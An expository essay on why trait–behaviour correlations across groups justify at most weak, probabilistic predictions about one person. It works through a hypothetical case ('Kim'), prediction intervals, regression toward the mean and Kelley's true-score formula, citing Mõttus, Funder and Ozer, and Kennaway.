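# Why correlations between traits and behaviour across a group do not justify predicting one person's personality

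## The inference from a group to one person

Personality psychology studies how people differ in character and how those differences relate to what they do. Many of its findings about behaviour are correlations across a few hundred or a few thousand people, in which those who score higher on a trait tend to do more or less of something. Such a correlation does not justify a conclusion about a particular person. Even if talkative people tend to be extraverts, a man who talks a great deal may not be one.

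Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) named this step "G2i" in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, a paper about American trials. A scientist can tell a jury what research has found about the conditions that lead to false confessions, but the jury has to decide whether a particular suspect confessed falsely. The paper calls testimony about the general finding "framework" evidence, and testimony that the case at hand is an instance of it "diagnostic" evidence. It argues that courts should hold the two to different standards. In ordinary life, people often fail to separate them and treat a correlation found across thousands of people as a diagnosis of someone they know.

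### Traits, behaviours and correlations

A trait is a relatively stable way in which people differ from one another. Psychologists most often use a set called the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness (self-discipline and rule-following), extraversion (roughly, outgoingness), agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). They measure these traits with a questionnaire on which people rate how well short descriptions, such as "talkative", fit them. Each person's score for a trait is the total of their answers to the items about that trait. Psychologists usually interpret this total by comparing it with other people's, so a high extraversion score is one that is higher than most people's.

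Psychologists also derived the five traits themselves by comparing people. As Godman and Bellander explain in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, they used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding answers that rise and fall together across a large sample. In *Personality Is Linked to Genes, New Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), the genetic epidemiologist Michel Nivard compares questionnaires with genetic tests and says a questionnaire is still the best tool for learning about one's own traits. Inferring traits from behaviour matters mostly when nobody has the person's questionnaire answers, only something the person did.

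A behaviour measure is a number for how much of a behaviour occurred, such as hours slept, messages sent or days absent from work. It can come from the person's own report or from a device, and the two may disagree. *People high in neuroticism report sleeping less* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people prone to worry said they slept less, but recordings from wrist monitors did not match their reports. Neuroticism may be related more to how people perceive and report their sleep than to how long they sleep. Anyone inferring neuroticism from poor sleep therefore needs to know whether the correlation came from self-reports or from a device.

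The standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of scores from their average, lets us compare traits and behaviours measured in different units. When scores follow a bell-shaped curve, about two in three people score within 1 SD of the average, and only about two in a hundred score more than 2 SD above it.

The correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two variables follow a straight-line relation across a sample. The recipe is short. Express each person's two scores as distances from the average, in SDs, then multiply them together, then average the products over everybody:

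r = average of (behaviour score in SDs × trait score in SDs)

The correlation r is calculated from the product of each person's deviations from the two averages. This product is positive for someone who is above average on both variables or below average on both, and negative for someone who is above average on one and below on the other. At r = 1, a person's position on one variable determines their position on the other, while at r = 0 there is no straight-line trend.

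A scatterplot of 100 people shows this. Each person is a dot, placed further to the right the more they do the behaviour and higher up the more extraverted they are. A vertical and a horizontal line through the two averages divide the plot into quarters. If r is 0, each quarter holds about 25 dots. If r is .30 and both variables are bell-shaped, the cloud of dots tilts slightly, though the tilt might be hard to see without the lines. About 60 dots then lie in the lower-left and upper-right quarters, and the other 40 belong to people who are above average on one variable and below average on the other.

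"Group-level correlation" here means a correlation computed across people, with one data point per person. The term does not cover correlations between the averages of whole groups, such as countries, which can be quite different.

Correlations in psychology are most often between about .15 and .25, and rarely much above .30 (Mõttus, 2022, *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*). In *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*, Gignac and Szodorai (2016) collected 708 correlations from meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. The median was .19, a quarter were above .29, and fewer than 3% were as large as .50.

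### The argument and its assumptions

Suppose a phone app has recorded how much time a person called Kim spent in conversation over a month. Kim's result is 2 SD above the average, higher than about 98 people in 100. Suppose also that the same measure correlated .30 with extraversion in a large study, and that Kim has never been given a questionnaire.

All these figures are made up, but .30 is a fair and even generous choice. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel named it as the upper limit for predicting behaviour from traits, and *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) counts it as a large effect by the field's standards.

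The tempting argument about Kim then runs as follows.

1. Across a sample of people, conversation time correlates with extraversion.
2. Kim spends a great deal of time in conversation.
3. So Kim has a high level of extraversion.

Both premises are true by stipulation, but the conclusion would strictly follow only if the correlation were 1. With a correlation of .30, Kim could be almost anywhere on extraversion. The premises can still be evidence, but many other things must be true before they support much of a conclusion.

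First, the correlation has to be strong enough, and a well-established correlation can still be weak. Funder and Ozer stress that statistical significance is separate from effect size, because with a large enough sample, researchers can be practically certain that a very small correlation is real. Scientists may therefore have shown that a trait and a behaviour are linked, even though the link is too weak for anyone to infer much about Kim. How strong the correlation must be depends on what one wants to conclude.

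A prediction about one person must also account for the population average. Before the phone recording is examined, the best guess about Kim's extraversion is the average, because people cluster there. The recording is a reason to move away from that guess, and the size of the correlation determines how far. Inferring that Kim is 2 SD from the average in extraversion because Kim is 2 SD from the average in conversation treats the correlation as 1, when it is .30.

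The inference also depends on whether Kim belongs to the population studied. Suppose the sample was a cross-section of the public and Kim works in a call centre. Kim's conversation time then depends heavily on Kim's shifts, and "2 SD above average" compares Kim with people who do not talk for a living. Faigman and colleagues make the same point about storms. Meteorologists' models project how similar storms usually develop, but whether the approaching storm is of that kind is itself a matter of probability.

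Kim was not in the study, so the relation also has to hold in new cases. Published correlations tend to be too high because journals favour statistically significant results, which are larger on average. Funder and Ozer think a reported correlation of .40 or more is probably a gross overestimate that will rarely appear in a large sample or a replication. If the .30 for conversation time came from one small study, the figure that applies to Kim may well be lower.

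Even if all of this holds, Kim's phone data are evidence only of how extraverted Kim is relative to other people. They do not show how extraversion works within Kim, such as whether Kim talks more on days of feeling outgoing, or would become less extraverted by talking less. Inferring that requires the further assumption that differences between people arise from the same process that runs within each of them.

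Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, describe a hypothetical case in which coffee makes every person who drinks it more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most are the least neurotic, perhaps because nervous people avoid it. In this case, the correlation across people is no guide to how coffee affects any one of them.

Borsboom and colleagues go further, arguing that a statement about differences between people is "literally meaningless" when read as a statement about a single individual, because no situation containing only one person could make it true. They are right about the correlation itself, since Kim alone does not have one. But "Kim is more extraverted than most people" is meaningful, even though it also needs other people to be true. Their argument is a reason not to read the correlation as a description of Kim's inner workings,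 but it doesn't rule out using the correlation as evidence of where Kim stands among others.

### Four things the conclusion might mean

"So Kim has a high level of extraversion" is loose enough to cover several claims, which call for very different amounts of support.

The statement about Kim might be shorthand for the claim that people who talk as much as Kim does are, on average, more extraverted than people in general. This follows almost directly from the correlation, provided the relation is roughly a straight line. But the claim doesn't describe Kim's own personality, and it would be just as true if Kim were painfully shy.

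Or it might be a probability for Kim, such as the chance that Kim belongs to the most extraverted third of the population. That chance is one in three before anyone knows anything about Kim, and the recording raises it. Calculating the increase requires the correlation and the right comparison group. Such a probability can be accurate across many people like Kim without identifying which of them are the extraverts.

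A numerical trait score would express Kim's extraversion as a number of standard deviations above average. The score rests on the same evidence as a probability, though it looks more exact. Everyone with Kim's conversation time receives the same estimate, however much they differ from one another, so the score means little without a margin of error.

Finally, someone might simply state that Kim is an extravert, with no number or margin of error. People usually want this kind of answer, and so do courts. Faigman and colleagues observe that scientists describe their results statistically, while trial courts ask experts to describe them categorically. A categorical statement requires the strongest evidence, and a correlation of .30 is far too weak to justify one.

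Mõttus similarly advises against drawing categorical conclusions about any real person from typical correlations. He recommends that researchers either limit their statements to large groups or give numerical probabilities for individuals, so he accepts that correlations can have some bearing on individuals. Some of the disagreement over whether group findings "apply to individuals" seems to come from the ambiguity of that phrase, since one side rejects categorical conclusions about a person while the other defends probabilistic ones.

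### How the wording carries people across

People rarely set the argument out in steps. More often, the wording of a sentence implies it. A summary line in Petrova's *Survey reveals associations between Big Five personality traits and nightmare coping habits* (2026) reads "extroverts prefer to talk about their bad dreams", without "on average" or "somewhat more often". Scientific American's headline for Jones's article, *How introverted or extroverted you are may influence how you use AI*, addresses the reader directly. YourTango's *People Who Prefer Long Showers & Short Conversations* (2026), a lifestyle piece rather than a source of findings, goes from behaviour to trait, as the argument about Kim does, with the claim that "someone" with these two preferences will usually have a set of "specific personality traits as well".

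Readers can also easily reverse the sentence about extraverts by mistake. Even if most extraverts talk about their nightmares, plenty of other people might too, so a person who talks about nightmares may well not be an extravert.

"Extroverts prefer to talk about their bad dreams" is what linguists call a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most" in it. Generics are hard to refute because they tolerate exceptions. In an example from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a single boy who does not play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". Listeners therefore cannot tell from a generic how many exceptions there are. A correlation of .15 and one of .80 can both reach the public as "extraverts talk more".

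Psychologists also write this way. DeJesus and colleagues reviewed 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% described results with generics and 73% did not mention the participants' race (summary reprinted in *Recently in the sister blog*, 2020). Readers therefore often have little information for judging whether Kim belongs to the population studied.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how a finding's wording affects how broadly readers think it applies. They showed 432 people and two chatbots eighteen one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared to some participants as a generic, to others in the past tense, and to others with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They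 rated the generics about a third of a point broader than either alternative. Psychologists rated the generics about a third of a point narrower than laypeople did, so the public may read a psychologist's generic more broadly than the psychologist meant it.

These differences are modest, and the scale measures how many people a finding seems to cover, not what readers conclude about somebody they know. But a reader who believes a finding covers nearly everyone needs only a small further inference to apply it to Kim.

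Adding a hedge such as "likely" does not always make a claim accurate. Mõttus calls the phrase "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" almost always incorrect. If "high" means the top third, the phrase is true of more than half of the people high in x only when the correlation is above about .40. Reporting a finding in the past tense works better. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, it made the finding seem less broad and, if anything, slightly more credible.

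## What a correlation says about one person

Kim spends more time in conversation than about 98 people in 100, and conversation time correlates .30 with extraversion. Two short formulas turn these facts into an estimate of Kim's extraversion and a margin of error. They hold when both variables follow bell-shaped curves, and they treat every score as a number of SDs above or below average:

best guess = r × known score

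remaining spread = √(1 − r²)

The best guess of Kim's extraversion is the average extraversion of everyone who talks as much as Kim. Whenever r is below 1, this guess is closer to the population average than Kim's known score is, which is called regression toward the mean. The remaining spread is the SD of those people's actual extraversion around that average.

The formula for the remaining spread comes from adding variances. A variance is the square of an SD, so extraversion has a variance of 1 in these units. Multiplying everyone's conversation score by r gives guesses with a variance of r². The errors are uncorrelated with the guesses, so the two variances add up to 1. The errors therefore have a variance of 1 − r² and an SD of √(1 − r²).

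The best guess for Kim's extraversion is .30 × 2, or 0.6 SD above average. The spread around that guess is √(1 − .09), or about 0.95 SD, compared with 1 SD without the phone recording. People who all talk as much as Kim therefore differ from one another in extraversion almost as much as people in general do.

A prediction interval is the range in which one new person's value will fall with a stated probability, usually 95%. On a bell-shaped curve, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 SDs of the average, so Kim's interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.95, or about −1.3 to +2.5. At the bottom of that range, Kim would be less extraverted than about 90% of people, and at the top, more extraverted than about 99%.

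The same curve gives Kim about a 74% chance of being more extraverted than average, compared with 50% for a random person, and about a 57% chance of being in the most extraverted third, compared with 33%. The conclusion of the tempting argument, that Kim is at least 2 SD above average in extraversion, has about a 7% chance of being true. That is three times the chance for a random person, but still very low.

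### How slowly the interval narrows

The table shows how Kim's case would change if the correlation were different. Kim's conversation time stays 2 SD above average throughout.

| Correlation | Remaining spread | Reduction in spread | Best guess for Kim | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 SD | 0% | 0 | −2.0 to +2.0 |
| .1 | 0.99 SD | 0.5% | +0.2 | −1.8 to +2.2 |
| .3 | 0.95 SD | 5% | +0.6 | −1.3 to +2.5 |
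| .5 | 0.87 SD | 13% | +1.0 | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| .7 | 0.71 SD | 29% | +1.4 | 0.0 to +2.8 |
| .9 | 0.44 SD | 56% | +1.8 | +0.9 to +2.7 |

The best guess rises in proportion to r, but the spread hardly shrinks until r is large, because it depends on r squared, which is tiny when r is small. The interval reaches below the average until r is about .7, even though Kim's conversation time is extreme. For someone whose conversation time is less unusual, r would have to be even higher.

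*On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) recommends routinely reporting the percentages in the third column, as a reminder of how hard it is to predict individuals. It also points out that halving the prediction interval takes a correlation of .87. The statistician Truman Kelley had already named the remaining spread the "coefficient of alienation" in 1919. In 1928 the psychologist Clark Hull tabulated the reduction as "forecasting efficiency" and remarked on how small it was for correlations below .5, but few people quoted such tables afterwards.

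The calculation assumes that extraversion rises in a straight line with conversation time, that its spread is the same at every level of conversation time, and that the errors follow a bell curve. Real phone data may violate all of these assumptions. A few people probably talk far more than everyone else, and extraversion might level off among them, in which case 0.6 would be too high a guess for Kim. A better model would correct the guess but is unlikely to make it precise, because the relation is weak.

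### Why a bigger study does not help

Researchers can estimate a correlation precisely and still be unable to predict Kim's personality. A confidence interval, the margin of error usually published with a result, describes uncertainty about a population value, such as a correlation or an average. It shrinks as the sample grows. A prediction interval for Kim must also account for the differences between Kim and other people with the same conversation time, which a larger sample does not reduce.

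Suppose a study of 100 people and a study of 10,000 both find a correlation of exactly .30:

| 95% interval for | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| the correlation | .11 to .47 | .28 to .32 |
| the average extraversion of people who talk as much as Kim | +0.2 to +1.0 | +0.56 to +0.64 |
| Kim's own extraversion | −1.3 to +2.5 | −1.3 to +2.5 |

With a hundred times as many people, the interval for the average becomes ten times narrower, while Kim's stays the same to one decimal place. For a score 2 SD above average in a sample of n people, the uncertainty about the average is the remaining spread times √(5/n), which approaches zero as n grows. The uncertainty about Kim is the remaining spread times √(1 + 5/n). The 1 is there because Kim may differ from the average of similar people, and it doesn't shrink as n grows.

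A tiny p-value doesn't make predictions about one person more accurate either. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the true correlation were zero. In the study of 10,000 people, it would have more than 200 zeros after the decimal point, but the correlation would still be .30.

People who work with statistics also confuse how precisely a study has estimated a result with how much individual outcomes vary. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments that pictured the uncertainty in the same scientific findings in different ways. They conclude that scientists' habit of stressing the precision of an estimate over the variation in individual outcomes can cause sizable misperceptions of what a result implies, even among experts.

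A large sample reduces the risk of using the wrong correlation to predict Kim's personality. *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* (Kennaway, 1998) calculates how high an observed correlation must be for researchers to be 95% confident that the true correlation is at least .2. It must be .35 with 100 participants and .52 with 20. A correlation of .30 in a small study is therefore compatible with a true correlation near zero.

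### Low, middle and high thirds

Standard deviations and intervals mean little to most people, so Mõttus expresses correlations more simply. He divides people into a low, a middle and a high third on each of two variables and counts how often the thirds match. If the variables were unrelated, a person in the top third on one would have a 33% chance of being in the top third on the other. He simulated large numbers of people with bell-shaped scores to see how much this chance changes with different correlations.

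| Correlation | Example | Top third on one, top third on the other | Top third on one, bottom third on the other | Middle third on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | conscientiousness and physical health | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| .25 | conscientiousness and job performance | 44% | 24% | 34% |
| .50 | a person's own rating of a trait and an acquaintance's | 55% | 14% | 38% |
| .90 | the same questionnaire taken twice, two weeks apart | 80% | 1% | 62% |

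The two middle columns give the chances for someone in the top third on one variable, and the last column gives them for someone in the middle third. At a correlation of .25, which is high for psychology, most people in the top third on one variable are not in the top third on the other. Even at .50, only slightly more than half are. Self-ratings and ratings by people who knew the person well typically correlated at .50, so someone who scores as highly extraverted on their own ratings has almost an even chance of not doing so on a friend's.

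The last column shows that someone in the middle third on one variable could be almost anywhere on the other. This is surprising, and Mõttus admits he had never thought about it before he tried the method. He explains that a person in the middle third can shift up or down between the two variables, while a person in the top third can only shift down.

The formulas at the start of this section lead to the same result. We can learn about a person from a score if it moves our best guess away from the average or narrows the spread around it. If Kim's conversation time were exactly average, our best guess would still be average extraversion. Only the spread would change, shrinking by 5%, which would raise the chance that Kim is in the middle third from 33% to 35%. So learning that someone talks an ordinary amount is almost no evidence that the person is neither an introvert nor an extravert, although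 it may feel like evidence.

These percentages depend on the cutoffs. With a correlation of .25, a person in the top quarter on one variable has a 36% chance of being in the top quarter on the other. The figure for thirds is 44%. Either percentage means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance, which is 25% for quarters and 33% for thirds.

At a correlation of .25, someone in the top third on conscientiousness has a 44% chance of being in the top third on job performance and a 24% chance of being in the bottom third. That person is more likely than not to miss the top third, but is also nearly twice as likely to be in the top third as in the bottom one. Mõttus emphasises how often a match fails because he is warning against the claim that a person high on one variable is high on the other. The comparison between the top and bottom thirds may be more useful to somebody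 who only wants to know whether high or low performance is more likely.

### Guessing which side of the average

Kennaway, a computer scientist, asks for less than a third. Given only that someone is above or below average on one variable, how often would we be right to guess that the person is on the same side of the average on the other? For bell-shaped variables the answer is

share of correct guesses = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

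with the angle in radians. He writes it in a different but equivalent form, which he obtains by squeezing the tilted, oval cloud of a scatterplot into a circle and measuring how much of the circle falls in the two matching quarters.

With a correlation of .30, the formula gives 60%, the same share as in the scatterplot of 100 people. It gives 67% at .5, 80% at .8 and 86% at .9. Being right 95% of the time requires a correlation of about .988, and being right 99% of the time requires about .9995. Nobody finds correlations this high between a trait and a behaviour. There is also no way to tell which guesses are wrong, as Kennaway stresses.

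The 60% is an average over everybody, including the many people so close to the middle that a guess about which side they are on is little better than chance. Kim's chance of being above average is higher, at 74%, because Kim is far from the middle. Kennaway therefore asks how extreme a person must be for the guess to have a 95% chance of being right. At a correlation of .30, Kim's conversation time would have to be about 5.2 SD above average, and only about one person in six million is that far from the average in either direction. At a correlation of .5, about 4 people in 1,000 are extreme enough, and at .9, about 43 in 100.

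He also asks what correlation would give 95% of people a prediction that is 95% certain. He answers that it must be above .99995, but his own formula gives about .9993. The error makes no practical difference, since personality research doesn't find correlations as high as either figure.

Kennaway takes the 95% standard from significance testing, on the ground that individuals might want the same standard for themselves that scientists apply to trends. But significance tests use 95% to limit how often researchers will announce a relation where there is none. It is hard to see why the same number should also be the minimum for how often a judgement about a person must be correct.

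Personality questionnaires would fail the test too. A good questionnaire taken twice within two weeks gives scores that correlate about .90, so by Kennaway's formula about 14% of people would move from one side of the average to the other. A standard that rules out using a questionnaire to predict its own result two weeks later is probably too strict for most purposes. The standard also counts every error equally, though many of those 14% will have moved only from slightly above average to slightly below it, or the reverse, and misclassifying them matters little.

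How sure we need to be about a prediction depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A host deciding whether to seat Kim next to a shy guest can reasonably act on a 74% chance that Kim is more outgoing than average, but that level of certainty would be unacceptable for a psychiatric diagnosis. Kennaway is still right that typical correlations cannot support a statement about Kim that has to be right nearly every time. He is also right that an institution which relies on such predictions can do well on average without needing to judge any particular person correctly, just as a casino doesn't need to win any particular bet.

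### Why defenders of modest correlations object

Many psychologists think the presentations so far make a correlation of .30 look weaker than it is. They convert correlations into percentages with a different method, the binomial effect size display. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal & Rubin, 1982) introduced it. The display assumes two groups of equal size, such as treated and untreated patients, and an overall recovery rate of 50%. The recovery rate is then 50% plus half the correlation in the treated group and 50% minus half the correlation in the untreated group.

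The average effect of psychotherapy was a correlation of .32, which critics could say accounted for "only 10% of the variance". In the binomial effect size display, the same correlation becomes a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%, which few patients would call negligible. Funder and Ozer apply the display to a correlation of .30 and get 65% correct predictions and 35% incorrect ones, a ratio of almost two to one.

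These figures fit variables with only two values, such as treated or untreated. Extraversion and conversation time have more than two, and splitting each at the average gives the 60% from Kennaway's formula. Mõttus, in *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?*, ran a simulation and got 59.7%, not 65%. Funder and Ozer concede the point in a footnote, where they suggest adding a third of the correlation instead of half. Their rule of thumb is nearly identical to Kennaway's formula, because arcsin(r) is close to r when r is small and π is close to 3, so the two camps agree on the arithmetic in Kim's case.

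The display can also mislead when the overall success rate is not 50%. Funder and Ozer cite the correlation of .03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, which meant about 85 fewer attacks among some 11,000 people, or fewer than one per hundred. The display would turn .03 into success rates of 51.5% and 48.5%, a difference of three per hundred. Thompson and Schumacker (1997), in *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display*, conclude that the display suits only two-by-two tables, and even there adds little to the raw percentages.

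#### r, r² and the remaining spread

Much of the low reputation of a .30 correlation comes from squaring it. The square, .09, is the share of the variance in one variable that the other "explains", and researchers often put "only" in front of it. Funder and Ozer consider this actively misleading and illustrate it with a coin game. A player tosses a nickel, worth 5 cents, and a dime, worth 10, and keeps whichever coins land heads. The total winnings correlate .45 with the nickel and .89 with the dime. The dime matters twice as much as the nickel, and the correlations reflect that ratio, but their squares, 20% and 80%, make the dime seem four times as important.

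Like Funder and Ozer, Piaget-Rossel and Rousson object to r² because variance is in squared units. They compare using it to working out the share of a budget that goes on rent in squared dollars. They replace r² with the percentage by which the correlation narrows the prediction interval, while Funder and Ozer replace it with r itself. For a correlation of .30, Piaget-Rossel and Rousson would report 5% instead of 9%, and Funder and Ozer would report .30.

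The correlation r and the reduction in the prediction interval differ because they measure different things. The correlation measures how far the average moves. When r is .3, people who are 1 SD higher on conversation time are, on average, 0.3 SD higher on extraversion. This is the sensible quantity for comparing the influence of two coins or two traits. The reduction in the prediction interval measures how much more precisely we can predict one person's score. Funder and Ozer count .5 as half of a perfect correlation, people who think in explained variance count .71, and Piaget-Rossel and Rousson count .87.

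Funder and Ozer make a good case against using r² to measure the size of an effect. But switching from r² to r doesn't help anyone judge Kim. A correlation of .30 sounds more impressive than 9% of the variance, but Kim's interval runs from −1.3 to +2.5 either way.

#### Small effects that add up

A second defence is that although small correlations predict single events badly, life consists of a great many events. In the classic example, from *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variance in a single baseball at-bat, one player's turn at trying to hit the ball, is due to differences in skill between major-league players. He assumed that players average about 27 hits per 100 at-bats, with an SD of 2.5 hits between players. The variance due to skill is then .025², and the total variance of an outcome that is either a hit or not is .27 × .73. Dividing the first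 by the second shows that skill explains about a third of 1% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of .056.

Abelson had also put the question to faculty and graduate students in Yale's psychology department. The median of their 61 answers was 25%, too high by a factor of about 75. He concluded that their intuition wasn't simply wrong, since skill does matter over a season. On his assumptions, the correlation between a player's skill and hitting record rises from .056 for one at-bat to about .80 over 550, roughly a season's worth, but any single at-bat remains just as hard to predict.

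Funder and Ozer apply the idea to personality. They imagine an agreeable student arriving at college, where agreeableness correlates only .05 with whether any one social encounter goes well. At 20 encounters a day, she has had 550 in less than a month, and they expect her agreeableness to show in her popularity by then. Effects can also add up across people. Extraversion correlates .09 with how much somebody spends on holiday shopping. That is too weak to predict much about one customer, but they argue it is strong enough to interest a department store.

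Mõttus agrees that a weak correlation can matter across a large group. He imagines a million people low in conscientiousness and supposes that the trait's correlation of .05 with health is entirely causal. If a cheap programme raised a tenth of them to a middling level of conscientiousness, nearly 2,000 people would move out of the least healthy third. The programme might be worth paying for, even though it would do nothing for the vast majority and nobody could say in advance whom it would help.

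Not every small effect adds up, however. Funder and Ozer mention habituation, in which people stop responding to something that keeps happening. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that anyone who claims small effects accumulate should provide evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. In the example of the agreeable student, the accumulation has been calculated but not yet observed.

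They also doubt that the aspirin case generalises. In an analogy they borrow from the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, wearing a bulletproof vest correlates very weakly with survival across a population because hardly anyone gets shot, yet a vest makes a great difference to those who do. Aspirin's correlation is similarly tiny because most of the people taking it would never have had a heart attack. Psychologists seldom study samples in which so few people stand to benefit, so a tiny correlation in psychology is less likely to hide a large effect on a few people.

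Abelson made an exception for variables that are already summaries, and gave summary measures of personality traits as his example. He wrote that one cannot expect the explained variance to grow through accumulation in such cases. This doesn't refute the story of the student, whose trait acts again in each encounter, but it does apply to Kim. Kim's phone data are a month's total, and the correlation of .30 is between that total and extraversion, so whatever small influence extraversion has on each conversation has already added up over the month. Recording Kim for longer would help only to the extent that one month is a poor sample of how much Kim usually talks.

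## Regression toward the mean and base rates

Kim's conversation time is 2 SD above average, but the best guess for Kim's extraversion is only 0.6 SD above average. This is because the weaker the evidence about a person, the closer an estimate should stay to what is true of the population. That means the population's average when estimating a score, and the base rate when estimating the probability that a person belongs to a category, such as people with a personality disorder. The base rate is the share of the population in that category. Textbooks usually treat the rule for scores as regression toward the mean and the rule for categories as Bayes' rule.

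### Tall parents and tall children

Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's two heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Tall couples had tall children, but the children were typically only two-thirds as far from average height as their parents. If a couple's mid-parent height was 3 inches above the average of 68¼ inches, their children were on average 2 inches above it.

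Galton thought heredity explained regression toward the mean. Children inherit partly from their parents and partly from remoter ancestors, who are on the whole of average height, so he compared the result to wine diluted with water. But his own table also showed that the mid-parents of a tall man deviated from the average only one-third as much as the man did. Dilution cannot explain this, because children do not affect their parents' heights. The statistician Stephen Senn, in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (2011), concludes that the phenomenon is statistical rather than genetic.

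The two fractions differ only because the average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height. Measured in SDs, both are about .47, the correlation between the heights of children and mid-parents. Regression is equally strong in both directions, and the best guess is again r × known score, the formula that gave Kim's 0.6. Regression is much stronger for personality than for height. Mõttus puts the typical correlation between a parent's trait and a child's at about .15, so if a parent is 2 SD above average on a trait, the best guess for the child is 0.3 SD above average.

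A group selected for extreme conversation time will include many people who have talkative jobs or long-distance partners and need not be unusually extraverted. A group selected for extreme extraversion will likewise include many people who live alone and work in silence. Each group is therefore less extreme on the variable not used to select it. This regression toward the mean happens without anything pushing people toward the average.

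Regression toward the mean can occur while the population as a whole stays as varied as before. Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for 1,000 people who received no treatment in between. The average and the spread were nearly the same both times, and the two readings correlated just under .8. At the first reading, 285 people had high blood pressure. Their average was more than 2 points lower at the second, so a doctor who recalled only these patients would have seen an improvement. The doctor would not have seen the people who went from normal to high, because they would not have been recalled.

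Regression toward the mean can also affect personality scores. Suppose a company gives its staff a questionnaire and sends the tenth who score lowest on conscientiousness on a course. Their average score will probably be higher on a second questionnaire even if the course had no effect. To find out whether it worked, the company would need to compare them with equally low scorers who didn't take it.

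### Kelley's formula for a test score

Even a good questionnaire measures a trait imperfectly, so its scores also regress toward the mean. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a person's true score as the average they would get over many repetitions of the measurement, for instance with different but equivalent questions. Measurement error is the difference between this average and the person's observed score. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores.

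Truman Kelley, the statistician behind the "coefficient of alienation", also gave the standard formula for estimating a true score:

estimated true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

If someone scores 70 on a questionnaire with a mean of 50 and a reliability of .80, the estimate of their true score is 50 + .80 × 20, or 66. The estimate would be 70 if the reliability were 1, and 50 for everybody if it were 0.

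The estimate is below 70 because more of the people who scored 70 were lucky than unlucky. Some have a true score of about 65, and error raised their score. Others have a true score of about 75, and error lowered it. Errors in the two directions are equally common, but far more people have a true score of 65 than of 75. Galton explained his result about tall men in the same way. Because so many people are of nearly average height, an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusually tall son of parents of fairly ordinary height than the typical son of exceptionally tall parents.

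The margin of error comes from a second formula:

standard error of estimation = SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability))

The standard error of estimate here is 10 × √(.80 × .20), or 4 points. About 95% of people who score 70 therefore have true scores between 58 and 74, and only about 16% have a true score above 70.

Test reports often print a different interval, centred on the observed score. It uses the standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − reliability), which is about 4.5 points here and gives a range of 61 to 79. This standard error describes how much one person's scores would vary around a fixed true score over repeated equivalent tests, not how the true scores of people who all got 70 are distributed. In 1979 Frank Dudek complained that textbooks and test guides often confused the two, and argued that an interval for a true score should be centred on the regressed estimate. *The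 Comedy of Measurement Errors* still finds widespread misinterpretations, many in authoritative sources.

There are good reasons to be cautious about Kelley's formula. True scores have a smaller SD than observed scores, about 8.9 points in this example. The estimate of 66 is therefore 1.6 SD above average on the questionnaire's usual scale, but 1.8 SD above average among true scores. Anyone who looks up 66 in the usual table of norms will place the person too low. Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, proposes rescaling the regressed estimate to avoid this problem. Both kinds of estimate are still in use. Little was known about how they behave when the mean and reliability come from a limited sample until van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*.

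The formula also needs the right reliability. Researchers often calculate reliability from a single sitting, by checking how consistently people answer the different items. Lee and Harris point out that this leaves out variation between occasions and so tends to overestimate reliability. If people's answers depend partly on their mood that day, using this figure in the formula will give an estimate too close to the observed score.

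IQ tests are among the most reliable psychological measures. But according to *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological measurement, they can usually narrow a person's IQ only to a range of around 10 points, or two-thirds of an SD. A month of phone data is much weaker evidence about extraversion than an IQ test is about IQ.

### Why good predictions look dull

The rule limits how much predictions can vary. Each prediction of extraversion from conversation time is .30 times the person's conversation score, so the predictions have an SD of only .30. In general, the SD of well-calibrated predictions is r times the SD of the trait.

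Calibration here means that the people who receive a given prediction have that level of the trait on average. For example, people with a predicted extraversion of +0.6 should average +0.6. Predictions with a correlation of .30 and a standard deviation of .30 meet this condition. If a company stretches them until they vary as much as real people do, the correlation stays the same, but the predictions become overconfident, because people with a prediction of +2 will average only +0.6.

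With a correlation of .30, about 95% of well-calibrated predictions lie within 0.6 SD of the average. Fewer than one person in a thousand is predicted to be more than 1 SD from the average, although about a third of people are. If people are divided into thirds by their trait scores, the predictions place only about 7.5% of people more likely than not in the top third, and about 7.5% more likely than not in the bottom third. For the other 85%, no third has a probability above one half.

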